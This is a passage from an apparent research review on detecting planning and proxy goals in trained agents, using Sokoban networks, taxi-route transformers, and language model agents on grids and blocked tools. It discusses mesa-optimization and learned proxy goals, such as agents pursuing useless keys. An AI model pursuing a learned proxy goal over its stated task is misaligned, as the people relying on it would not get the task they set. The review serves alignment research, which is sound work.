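The network sometimes drops a route before trying it. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This could not work because the box would have blocked the agent from reaching both the side it needed to push from and another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows marking this route disappeared and a longer, workable route replaced them. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one of them.

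Tolman and Honzik's rats had to run into the block to discover it, but the DRC network can see the whole board and so has less need to. Even so, it rejected these routes because of what would happen several pushes later.

Bush and colleagues also tested blocked routes in five levels, adding a wall across a route the agent was planning to use after it had taken its first step. In every case, the decoded plan changed over the following steps to a route around the wall. In one level, the plan changed from pushing a box straight down to its target to pushing it right, down, left and then up. The first push in the new plan takes the box further from the target, so the compass policy would never have made that push.

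They then removed a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched to the new route in three of the five levels and kept to the old one in the other two. The agent could see the opening, so a lack of information can't explain the two failures. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones. If so, its failure to take the shortcut is a sign that it was following a stored plan, since a policy that recalculated the best route from each board would have switched.

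These ten levels are handmade illustrations, and Bush and colleagues give no success rate for a larger set. The levels show that the network can revise its plan when a wall appears, but not how reliably it does so.

### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the network stores but never uses. To check that the arrows guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them and watched what the agent did. They added the probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the numbers stored for a square:

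g′ = g + w(k)

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the shorter option. The edit marked the squares on the short route as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

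| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though results varied widely between sets of weights. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. But the probe weights did much better in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the arrows.

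Marking squares as "never" is rather like building a wall in the network's memory but not in the level itself. The agent then completed the level another way, although the researchers helped it by pointing to the start of the long route and kept marking the short one as "never" at every step.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder version of this test, trying to change single moves on difficult levels from a standard collection. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time on average. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck, the rate was 82.5%. Editing the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time on average, which suggests that on these levels the plan consists mainly of where the boxes should go.

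When the researchers stopped pushing the network towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This is close to a forced-deviation test, except that the researchers overrode the network's plan rather than its actions.

### How a wall removes a route

The team's later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network builds and drops routes. The team found that they could read the plan without probes. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. Many channels stand for a single direction, so a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

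The network starts a route by raising its activations for squares near a box or a target. Its learned weights then extend the route square by square, forward from the box and backward from the target. The route can turn, but the weights for continuing straight are stronger.

A wall produces negative numbers in the same channels. If a route runs into the wall, the weights that extend routes also carry the negative numbers back along it, removing its last few squares and sometimes the whole route. Another route can then replace it. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker one. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this competition in a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

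The network applies the same weights at every square, so a wall can have this effect wherever it appears. This would explain how the network handles layouts it was not trained on. The competition between routes may also explain why the network sometimes did not take a new shortcut, since an established route could suppress a new one while the new one was still forming.

This account supports the idea of search more than the 2024 paper did, which tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. At that time, the team had found no sign of the network holding competing plans at once. The later evidence is stronger because it comes from the network's weights as well as its activity, and the team found the same main mechanisms in four other trained copies. But the network's method is still approximate and suited to Sokoban,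 and some of the channels remain unexplained.

Taufeeque and colleagues had also tested larger boards in 2024. The last part of the network works only on boards of ten by ten squares, including the outer walls, so they replaced it with a simple readout of the next move. Without retraining, the network solved 64 of 484 levels with both sides longer than ten squares, and 221 of 486 levels no larger than its training boards. In simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how long it waited.

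In 2025, the team made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. The change helped it hold long routes in memory. Some of its failures on large boards were therefore probably capability failures, in which the network planned a route but couldn't hold it in memory. A tester who saw only the scores could easily have taken these failures as evidence that it didn't plan.

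### Revising a plan or reacting afresh

When a wall appears and the agent goes another way, it may have revised a stored plan, or it may work out each move from scratch, in which case the wall only changed the input. In a game where the whole board is visible, both can produce the same moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished them in the 2025 study by erasing what the plan channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network refill them from its latest observation. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels. There were more plan channels than other channels, but erasing the same number of each still left a larger drop for the plan channels, at 41.3%. The network therefore depends heavily on a plan that it keeps from one move to the next.

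Internal evidence can also explain behavior that looks aimless from outside. The network often walks in a small loop at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Most of these loops seem to give the network time to finish its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues showed in 2024 that the decoded plan improved faster during the loops than during other steps. When they made the network wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. When they trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those versions replaced many of the loops with waiting.

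Decoding a plan is less convincing without experiments that edit it. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied recurrent agents that had to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96-by-96 grid while seeing only their immediate surroundings. In a later account with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that they could decode an agent's future position with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They see this as a strong sign of planning, and note that planning would be hard to show from behaviour alone, because an agent walking towards food might be choosing one step at a time.

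But an agent's path can be predictable even if the agent didn't plan it. The lookup table stores no plan, yet anyone who knows which square it is on can predict the rest of its path. These agents had also been trained to keep track of their own position, which would make it easier to predict where they were going. The result is consistent with planning, but the Sokoban evidence is stronger because changing the stored route also changed what the agent did.

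### Familiar walls and the intended goal

The obstacle in the blocked-route examples was an ordinary Sokoban wall, though it appeared at an unusual time. The network puts negative numbers on the wall's square because it has learned to recognize walls. It might not do this for an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a hole in the floor, and could then plan a route through it.

Sokoban is also unusually well suited to this kind of planning, since the boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but say it is still unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

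More importantly for the question of proxy goals, the network pursued the intended goal throughout, forming routes to the targets that the reward was meant to make it fill. Bush and colleagues found that it still formed routes between boxes and targets on boards where the agent was missing and nothing could move, which suggests that the presence of a box and a target is enough to start route formation. The network might therefore also form a route to something that only looked like a target, and would probably plan around familiar walls to reach it, but these experiments did not include such a decoy.

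Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They compare the numbers in the plan channels to a learned value function that differs from the training reward in one small way. The reward penalizes every step, but the numbers don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Connecting first is thus a proxy for being short, but it affects only which route the network takes to the intended target.

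## Route-predicting transformers forced off their route

The Sokoban network receives the whole board, including the walls and the player's position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks that receive neither a map nor the current position. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to give turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The input is a code for the origin, a code for the destination and the list of turns so far, each a compass direction such as north or north-east. The network predicts the next turn, so it can give good directions only if it infers the taxi's current position from the origin and the turns so far.

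In their detour test, a forced deviation, the tester replaces some of the network's turns with other legal turns. Each replacement goes into the list of turns, so the network still has all the information it needs to track the taxi's position. No street closes, and the taxi can later return to a street it was kept off.

### Three kinds of training route

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street links. Vafa and colleagues built three training sets from it:

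- The shortest-path set takes the start and end points of real taxi rides and joins each pair by the shortest route. It has 2.9 million routes.
- The noisy set does the same after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic, with 50 different versions of the traffic. It has 31 million routes.
- The random-walk set starts anywhere and takes random turns for up to 100 steps. It has 91 million routes.

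Without detours, all three networks gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. At each turn, the tester then had a fixed probability of substituting either a random legal turn or the legal turn the network ranked lowest. Substitutions always left the destination reachable within the 100-turn limit. The table shows the share of rides that remained valid.

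| Training routes | Replacement | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Lowest-ranked | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

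Routes in the shortest-path training data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of replacement, about 68% of rides that long will have no replacements. The network completed 69% of rides, so one forced turn was probably enough to make a ride fail in most cases. The estimate is rough because route lengths vary and a random replacement can match the turn the network had chosen.

The random-walk network did much better even though the noisy network was the same size, with 1.5 billion adjustable weights, and processed more training data in total because it went through its set five times. Random walks include many pointless turns, but the noisy network's data contained only sensible routes, so a pointless turn put it in an unfamiliar situation, like the Amidar agent in off-policy states.

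### The argument for an incoherent map

All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity in more than 90% of cases. Vafa and colleagues argue that such results are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

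Two places can allow the same next turn and differ only several turns later, so Vafa and colleagues compare longer continuations. In their compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The tester samples 30 continuations after the first route. The network passes only if it also gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second route. The random-walk network passed about 50% of the time, the shortest-path network 10% and the noisy network 5%.

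A second test takes two routes that lead to different places and checks whether the network recognizes continuations that are legal from one but not the other. The random-walk network recognized nearly all of these continuations, while the other two recognized 20% and 24%. The random-walk network, which scored best on these tests, also coped best with detours.

They also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that does not exist, the algorithm added an imaginary street of up to half a mile, choosing the one that allowed the longest run of subsequent turns. The map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers put random errors into genuine routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was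 much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", and that this explained the trouble with detours.

The comparison with random errors does not consider that a network could have a good map but a wrong estimate of its position. Its next few turns would then fit some other part of the city, and the algorithm might need a long imaginary street to connect the two places. The drawing would look incoherent even if the network's map was coherent.

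Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between kinds of training data in the board game Othello, where they tested two existing networks that predict legal moves. When they replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, the network trained on championship games produced valid games only 5% of the time. The network trained on synthetic games did so 97% of the time, and about as often when they replaced half its moves.

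### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas replied in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026). Based on the random-walk network's internal activity, they argue that the network has an accurate map but makes illegal turns when its signal for the taxi's current position becomes unreliable.

To find the map, the researchers recorded the 1,600 numbers that make up the network's internal state at one layer. For each intersection v, they averaged these numbers over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The result, u(v), works as a location code. Comparing the network's current state with these codes identified the taxi's position correctly 99.7% of the time on new rides.

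As in the Sokoban work, the researchers then edited the code to find out whether the network uses it. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one turn from the destination but need different turns to reach it. When the taxi was at X, they changed the network's state h to

h′ = h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

If the network uses the code, it should now choose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93% of the 200 cases used to set the strength of the edit, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with the codes of random intersections. In a much larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the testable intersections.

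They also tested whether the network represented the streets connecting intersections. They inserted the code for one intersection, gave the network a turn and checked which location code grew most. For 76.6% of the streets tested, it was the code for the correct next intersection, out of 4,516 candidates. In a separate test, linear probes predicted where each legal turn would lead, including turns the taxi did not take. They were right 89.2% of the time at intersections not used to train the probes.

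The network carries forward a running estimate of its position rather than recalculating it from the full list of turns each time. When the researchers erased the location codes from earlier steps of rides about 30 turns long, they could read the current position only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Keeping the codes from the last six steps brought this back to 91.7%. An error in the estimate can therefore affect later turns, although several recent positions are available to correct it.

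### A signal for the direction of the destination

Beckmann and colleagues found a second signal, which they call a goal compass, that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. They sorted rides into 16 groups by this direction, averaged the network's state in each group, and combined the averages into two axes. The state's position on these axes gives the destination's direction with a median error of 18.1° on new rides.

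When they set this signal to a direction of their own choosing, the taxi went that way. Over rides of up to 12 turns, its overall heading differed from the chosen direction by a median of 18.1° as well. They also removed the signal and counted how many rides still reached the destination:

| Turns from origin to destination | 3–6 | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network unchanged | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
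| Direction signal removed | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Random signal of the same size removed | 100% | 100% | 98% | 94% |

After the removal, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but the taxi mostly failed to reach its destination. The network's ability to stay on the streets is therefore largely separate from its ability to head for a destination. The rides that still arrived may have done so by wandering, since each could last up to 128 turns and the network has another signal that detects arrival and makes it stop.

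The direction signal is similar to the compass policy in the grid example, except that another part of the network keeps the turns legal. Beckmann and colleagues describe no stored route like the one in the Sokoban network. The taxi's routes also meander, as random walks do. Successful rides to destinations 10 to 25 turns away averaged 3.7 times the length of the shortest route. A network could recover from many detours by repeatedly choosing legal turns that lead roughly the right way, so even the random-walk network's high scores are not good evidence that it replans by search.

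### Overlapping location codes

The network has to fit thousands of location codes into a state of 1,600 numbers, so the codes overlap. They are packed more tightly than this requires, with 244 dimensions accounting for 90% of their variation. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, while two unrelated codes would be close to 90° apart.

This overlap makes the taxi's position easier to confuse when the location signal is weak. Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength w, and another intersection's code lies at an angle θ to it. The second intersection then gets a reading of w cos θ without any noise at all. If noise adds n to its reading, it overtakes the true intersection when

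n > w(1 − cos θ)

At 48.1°, cos θ is about 0.67. The noise then has to exceed about 169 when w is 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in their repairs. It has to exceed only about 81 when w is 244, the median in one type of failure.

Most of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar codes. For 91% of intersections, the code is closer to the average code for intersections with the same legal turns than to the average for any other set of legal turns. The network may therefore represent the wrong intersection and still choose a turn that is legal at the right one. It can then use the earlier positions to correct its estimate. Illegal turns become likely when the signal for the right intersection is so weak that a less similar one determines the choice, or several wrong ones together influence it.

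The signal was weakest late in a ride when the destination was still far away. States with at least 60 turns taken and 20 or more still to go made up only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides. In the rides used to draw the map, they made up 5.4% of states but led to 57.4% of the illegal turns. Vafa and colleagues had chosen the origins and destinations for these rides at random, so they were typically 32 turns apart, compared with nine in training.

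The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed. In every pair, both routes produced the correct location code at the shared intersection. When they kept the routes the same and only moved the destination further away, the pass rate fell from 98% to 17%. The failures therefore mostly reflect errors on the long rides after the intersection, and are not good evidence that the network treats the intersection as two places.

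### Detours and repairs

Beckmann and colleagues studied detours in the hardest setting, where the network's lowest-ranked legal turn replaces its choice 75% of the time. A single forced turn disturbed the location code no more than a turn the network chose itself. But the lowest-ranked turn usually leads away from the destination, so repeated forcing produces long, improbable rides that are still far from it. On these rides, the location signal weakens and the same kinds of error appear as in the map-drawing rides.

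If this explanation is right, correcting the location signal should prevent illegal turns. The researchers tested this by removing the noise in the location code just before each illegal turn. In the rides used to draw the map, this cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. It also helped with every type of failure in the detour rides, where random changes of the same size cut the probability by at most 9%.

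They also reinforced the correct location code after every turn throughout a ride:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Map-drawing rides with no illegal turns | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Pairs that passed the compression test | 52.4% | 69.1% |

These repairs are strong evidence that position errors cause some of the failures. However, the constant reinforcement prevented only about a quarter of the failed detours. The rest may be partly due to the edit not fully restoring the signal, but other weaknesses probably contribute too. The edit also relies on the experimenter to work out where the taxi is, so it shows that the network can use a correct position but not that it can find one reliably.

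The detour figures in the two studies are not directly comparable. Vafa and colleagues reported 51% valid rides in this setting, and their margin of error suggests that they tested about 100 rides. Beckmann and colleagues got 63.1% from the original test code with 1,000 rides. To analyse the causes, they generated another 10,000 rides with their own version of the procedure and found illegal turns in 25.6% of them. A further 10.7% stopped in the wrong place, so their explanation of illegal turns leaves out nearly a third of the failures. They also did not analyse the random replacements behind the 74% figure in the original study.

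The rule that keeps the destination within reach also makes these scores harder to interpret. In the 10,000 rides, the typical distance to the destination grew to about 30 turns by the 60th turn, then shrank as the rule excluded more of the possible detours. Some rides may therefore have reached the destination partly because the rule stopped the tester from sending them further away.

The dispute is partly about what it means to recover a map. Vafa and colleagues define it by output, by whether the model gives a sequence of turns a non-negligible probability exactly when the streets allow that sequence. The random-walk network still fails that standard, whatever its internal state contains. But they also used its failures to argue that its internal picture of the city was incoherent, and the new evidence counts heavily against that claim.

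### Training for a consistent position

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, had already tried to improve performance on the same taxi data by changing the training. A transformer can look back at every earlier turn for each prediction, so ordinary training does little to make it keep one compact summary of where it is. They added a second task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next turn. This encourages the transformer to keep a summary that it can update one turn at a time. The extra network isn't needed after training.

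When random turns replaced 75% of the network's choices, the new method kept 95% of rides valid, compared with 85% for a transformer of the same size with ordinary training. A method that predicts several future turns at once also reached 95%, so the new method's extra task was not necessary for this result.

The 85% also can't be compared directly with the earlier 74%. Teoh and colleagues used a much smaller network and trained it on the random walks six times instead of once. They also tested only destinations within 50 turns of the origin, while Vafa and colleagues had allowed up to 100. They chose the shorter limit so that weak long-range planning would be less likely to be mistaken for a faulty map.

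Beckmann and colleagues later ran both smaller networks through the harder test with lowest-ranked turns. The ordinary one succeeded in 77.5% of rides and the one with the extra task in 78.5%, so the advantage from the extra task almost disappeared. Both did better than the original random-walk network, perhaps partly because of their longer training. All three have good internal maps, but in the map-drawing rides the original network represented the wrong intersection at 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the smaller ordinary network and 0.24% for the one with the extra task.

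### Failed detours with a goal signal intact

Beckmann and colleagues traced the causes of failure only in the original random-walk network, but they took some of the same internal measurements in the other networks. In the table, a location counts as reliable if they could read it correctly at least 90% of the time. The direction error is the difference between the direction they imposed and the direction the taxi took.

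| Network | Reliable locations | Next intersection read correctly | Direction error | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, original | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller | 99.7% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller, extra task | 99.9% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

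The evidence for a good internal map does not extend to the first two networks. Their street connections were hard to read, as were most of their locations with this method. A trained probe did much better, reading 92.3% of positions correctly in the shortest-path network. But editing the state along the probe's directions changed the next turn less often than editing it with the averaged location codes, so the information may be present in a form the network makes little use of.

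The two networks almost never completed a ride in this test, but both have a working signal for the direction of the destination, only slightly less accurate than the one in the random-walk networks. The scores alone therefore don't show that the networks had learned more than sequences of turns.

The same gap appeared early in the training of a smaller random-walk network. Its direction signal had an error of 24.6° after 1,500 of 300,000 training steps and 18.3° at the end, while the share of detour rides it completed rose from 4% to 77%. Its location codes became far more reliable over the same period.

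A failed detour test can therefore result from a poor map, a good map with an unreliable estimate of position, or a missing sense of direction, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. An illegal turn is a capability failure in all three cases. A tester could learn something about the goal from where the taxi was heading before it failed. A network with a working direction signal should still tend to choose turns towards the destination, while one without it should wander, as the random-walk network did when the researchers removed the signal.

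## Language model agents among walls, keys and doors

A large language model can attempt a navigation task that it wasn't trained for. The tester describes the surroundings and states the goal in a text prompt, and the model answers with a move. Most of the agents described so far had to learn their goal from reward, so they could learn the wrong one. With a language model, any proxy goal would have to come from earlier training and compete with the written instruction.

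### Detours described in words

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned experiments on human planning into prompts for eight language models. One prompt describes a lobby with two doors. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds 50 dollars. The detour version adds that a new room 7 leads through room 8 to room 6, and that the usual door to room 6 no longer opens. The model must then choose a room from the lobby, and the right answer is room 7. In a shortcut version, room 7 leads directly to room 6.

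The researchers also varied the layout and replaced the rooms with people or objects. The closed door made little difference to GPT-4's average score, which was 0.55 out of 1 on these detours and 0.58 when it only had to find the most rewarding path. Its average on the shortcuts was 0.56.

This is an easy test of replanning because the prompt spells out the new route room by room. Momennejad and colleagues suspected that the models did well only when they could pick a ready-made route out of the text. When a prompt listed connections one by one within a denser network, the models invented connections or went in circles. In one task that required a path to a neighbouring cluster, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at its least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the other settings.

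### GPT-OSS-20B on text grids

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on grids written as rows of symbols. The model sees every wall and its own position, and is prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It writes some reasoning, chooses one move and then receives the updated grid.

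The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with wall density from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each combination of size and density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. The tables show the share of moves that lay on a shortest route.

| Grid width | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

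| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

A search that makes occasional mistakes would show this decline, but so would the compass from the seven-by-seven grid, which performs perfectly without walls and gets stuck more often as walls are added.

Arghal and colleagues also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged their rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of these changes significantly affected success or accuracy. This is evidence against a habit of heading for one side or corner. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the compass would also do about equally well on both versions.

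### A key with no door

In the next test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Fewer than 3% of the agent's moves were non-optimal, and a non-optimal move has a fair chance of leading towards any given square. We would need to know how often such moves went towards the same square when it was empty. The pickups are better evidence where they took extra steps, since the prompt asked for as few steps as possible.

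A third grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent took the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs. That is unlikely to be chance if the agent would otherwise have used both paths equally, but the researchers don't report how often it took the same path in matching grids without a key. The results on rotated and reflected grids can't reveal a preference for that path, because an agent that always favours one of two shortest paths makes no wrong moves.

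The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference too small to show that the key did any harm.

### Proxy, distraction or instruction

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress this association in favour of the stated goal. That would make the key something like a learned proxy. But the agent took the useless key only 17% of the time. It could fetch a key every time it needed one, so if keys were its main goal, it should have taken the useless one far more often. Langosco and colleagues' reward-trained agent is a much clearer case of a learned proxy, because it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

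A simpler explanation is that the model may sometimes have misread the instructions and thought that collecting the key was part of the task. The prompt describes keys and doors in detail even when the grid has no door, and it states that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. It also reports before every move whether the agent is carrying the key.

The key could also be a distraction, an extra symbol that occasionally disrupts the model's route-finding. Small changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. If the attraction disappeared when the paragraph about keys was removed from the prompt, the prompt was probably responsible. If it remained, the researchers could replace the key with an unfamiliar object that the prompt calls useless. An equally strong attraction to that object would suggest distraction, while a weaker one would suggest that the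 model had learned something about keys.

A test of proxy pursuit would also need to leave the goal in the open and put the useless key behind a kind of barrier the agent had never encountered. If the agent went around the barrier to get the key, that would be much stronger evidence of proxy pursuit than the occasional detour seen here.

### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map in the model's internal activity. They trained a small neural network to classify each square as wall, open space, goal or agent from that activity, and it was right for about 70% to 76% of squares. A linear probe, the simpler method used on the Sokoban network, was right for only 39.1% on grids 11 squares wide. The decoded positions of the agent and goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but the decoded walls were much vaguer.

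On average, 57.9% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is suggestive, but a wrong move can easily count as right on the decoded map by chance. On a fairly open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so it can be enough for the map to misplace the agent or goal by one square. The figure was indeed highest on sparse grids, at 88.4%, and lowest in mazes, at 37.4%. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%), so the model must have been using information that the probe missed.

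Evidence for a stored plan was weaker. A decoder could predict the model's next move 66.5% of the time after the model had written its reasoning, up from 41.5% before. The best decoder predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1% of cases, but that rate is easy to beat because many routes contain long straight stretches.

Editing the route stored in the Sokoban network changed what the agent did. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with a language model, copying in activity from a run where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Copying one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers together could change it, but doing so for the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing the model another grid. The model may also do much of its planning in its written reasoning, which a decoder applied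 before that reasoning would miss.

### Hidden walls and long routes

Tolman and Honzik's rats had to discover the block and remember it. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model agent a similar task by hiding the parts of the grid it had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models reasoned mostly about the next step and made little use of earlier ones.

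These were informal observations, but *MazeEval* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In every failed run, the model visited the same cell at least ten times, although it hit walls less than once per run on average. The models could avoid the wall in front of them but made poor use of the record of where they had been.

Language models can struggle to plan long routes even when they are given the full layout. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025; later revised to include models from 2026) gave models a complete text description of a grid. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly predicted the end point of a given series of moves 92.1% of the time. But each of the four strongest models had a solution length beyond which its own plans mostly failed. In their written working, two Claude models planned by proposing L-shaped corridors, which should work well until the walls require many turns.

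The models had to write the whole plan at once, so one wrong move could make it fail. If each move had a 97% chance of being right, a 40-move plan would succeed only about 30% of the time. An agent that moves one step at a time can correct some of its errors. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, so more thinking time might have helped.

### Blocked tools

Most recent blocked-route tests of language model agents block software tools instead of corridors. These tools are functions the agent can call, for example to look up an order. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) wrote 830 questions that an agent could answer in at least two ways, using different functions from a library of 4,450. They disabled the first function the agent tried for each question and returned an error message with an instruction to try another.

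All five models tested did much worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% to 41.1% and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. In over half of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 just the three functions it needed, the closure made only a slight difference. Many agents therefore looked for another way but failed to find it, which is a capability failure.

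Persistence alone isn't good evidence of a goal. When only useless functions were available, Llama 3.3 often gave up, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep trying until its turns ran out. Developers have also reported agents that persisted past restrictions in real use, but these observations had no control run without the restriction for comparison.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tested newer models on 327 retail tasks that needed at least five tool calls. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of them with nothing blocked, around 30% when only one route remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Longer tasks were harder even without a block, so part of the last drop comes from the length of the route rather than the need to change course.

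Silent failures did the most damage. In one example, a tool that should report a refund's status returns the word "tuna", and an agent that accepts this answer has no reason to look for another route. When Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring each time they were about to stop with a wrong answer, most models improved by less than five percentage points, so giving up too early was not the main problem. In failed runs with blocked tools, 71.1% of the unhelpful calls came when the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward but called a different one.

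### Instructions that change halfway

Changing the request during a task is the closest equivalent to moving the target. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in 165 web tasks, such as shopping or editing a website. The agent started on an initial request, and about 60% of the way through they sent it a message that supplied a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. They judged every run by the final request.

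Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 91 tasks when the user sent a message adding a requirement, compared with 22 when the user didn't send it. After a correction, it succeeded in more than half of the tasks within about 15 actions. Without the correction, most models almost never succeeded. When the user only withdrew a condition, the message made less difference because agents often satisfied the final request without it.

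Changing the request during a run resembles a visible target move, since the message states what has changed. In the results, the agents often act on the latest instruction, but the comparison runs never received it, so they can't show how much the interruption itself hurt performance. Runs that began with the final request would provide a baseline for measuring that. Sorting the failures would also help, because an agent that carries on with the old request gets the same score as one that accepts the new request but can't complete it.

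## CoinRun: moved coins and a wall that can be walked through

To test whether an agent keeps pursuing a proxy goal past obstacles, researchers need an agent that has learned one. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't trained on. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving hazards in between. The level ends when the character hits a hazard or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

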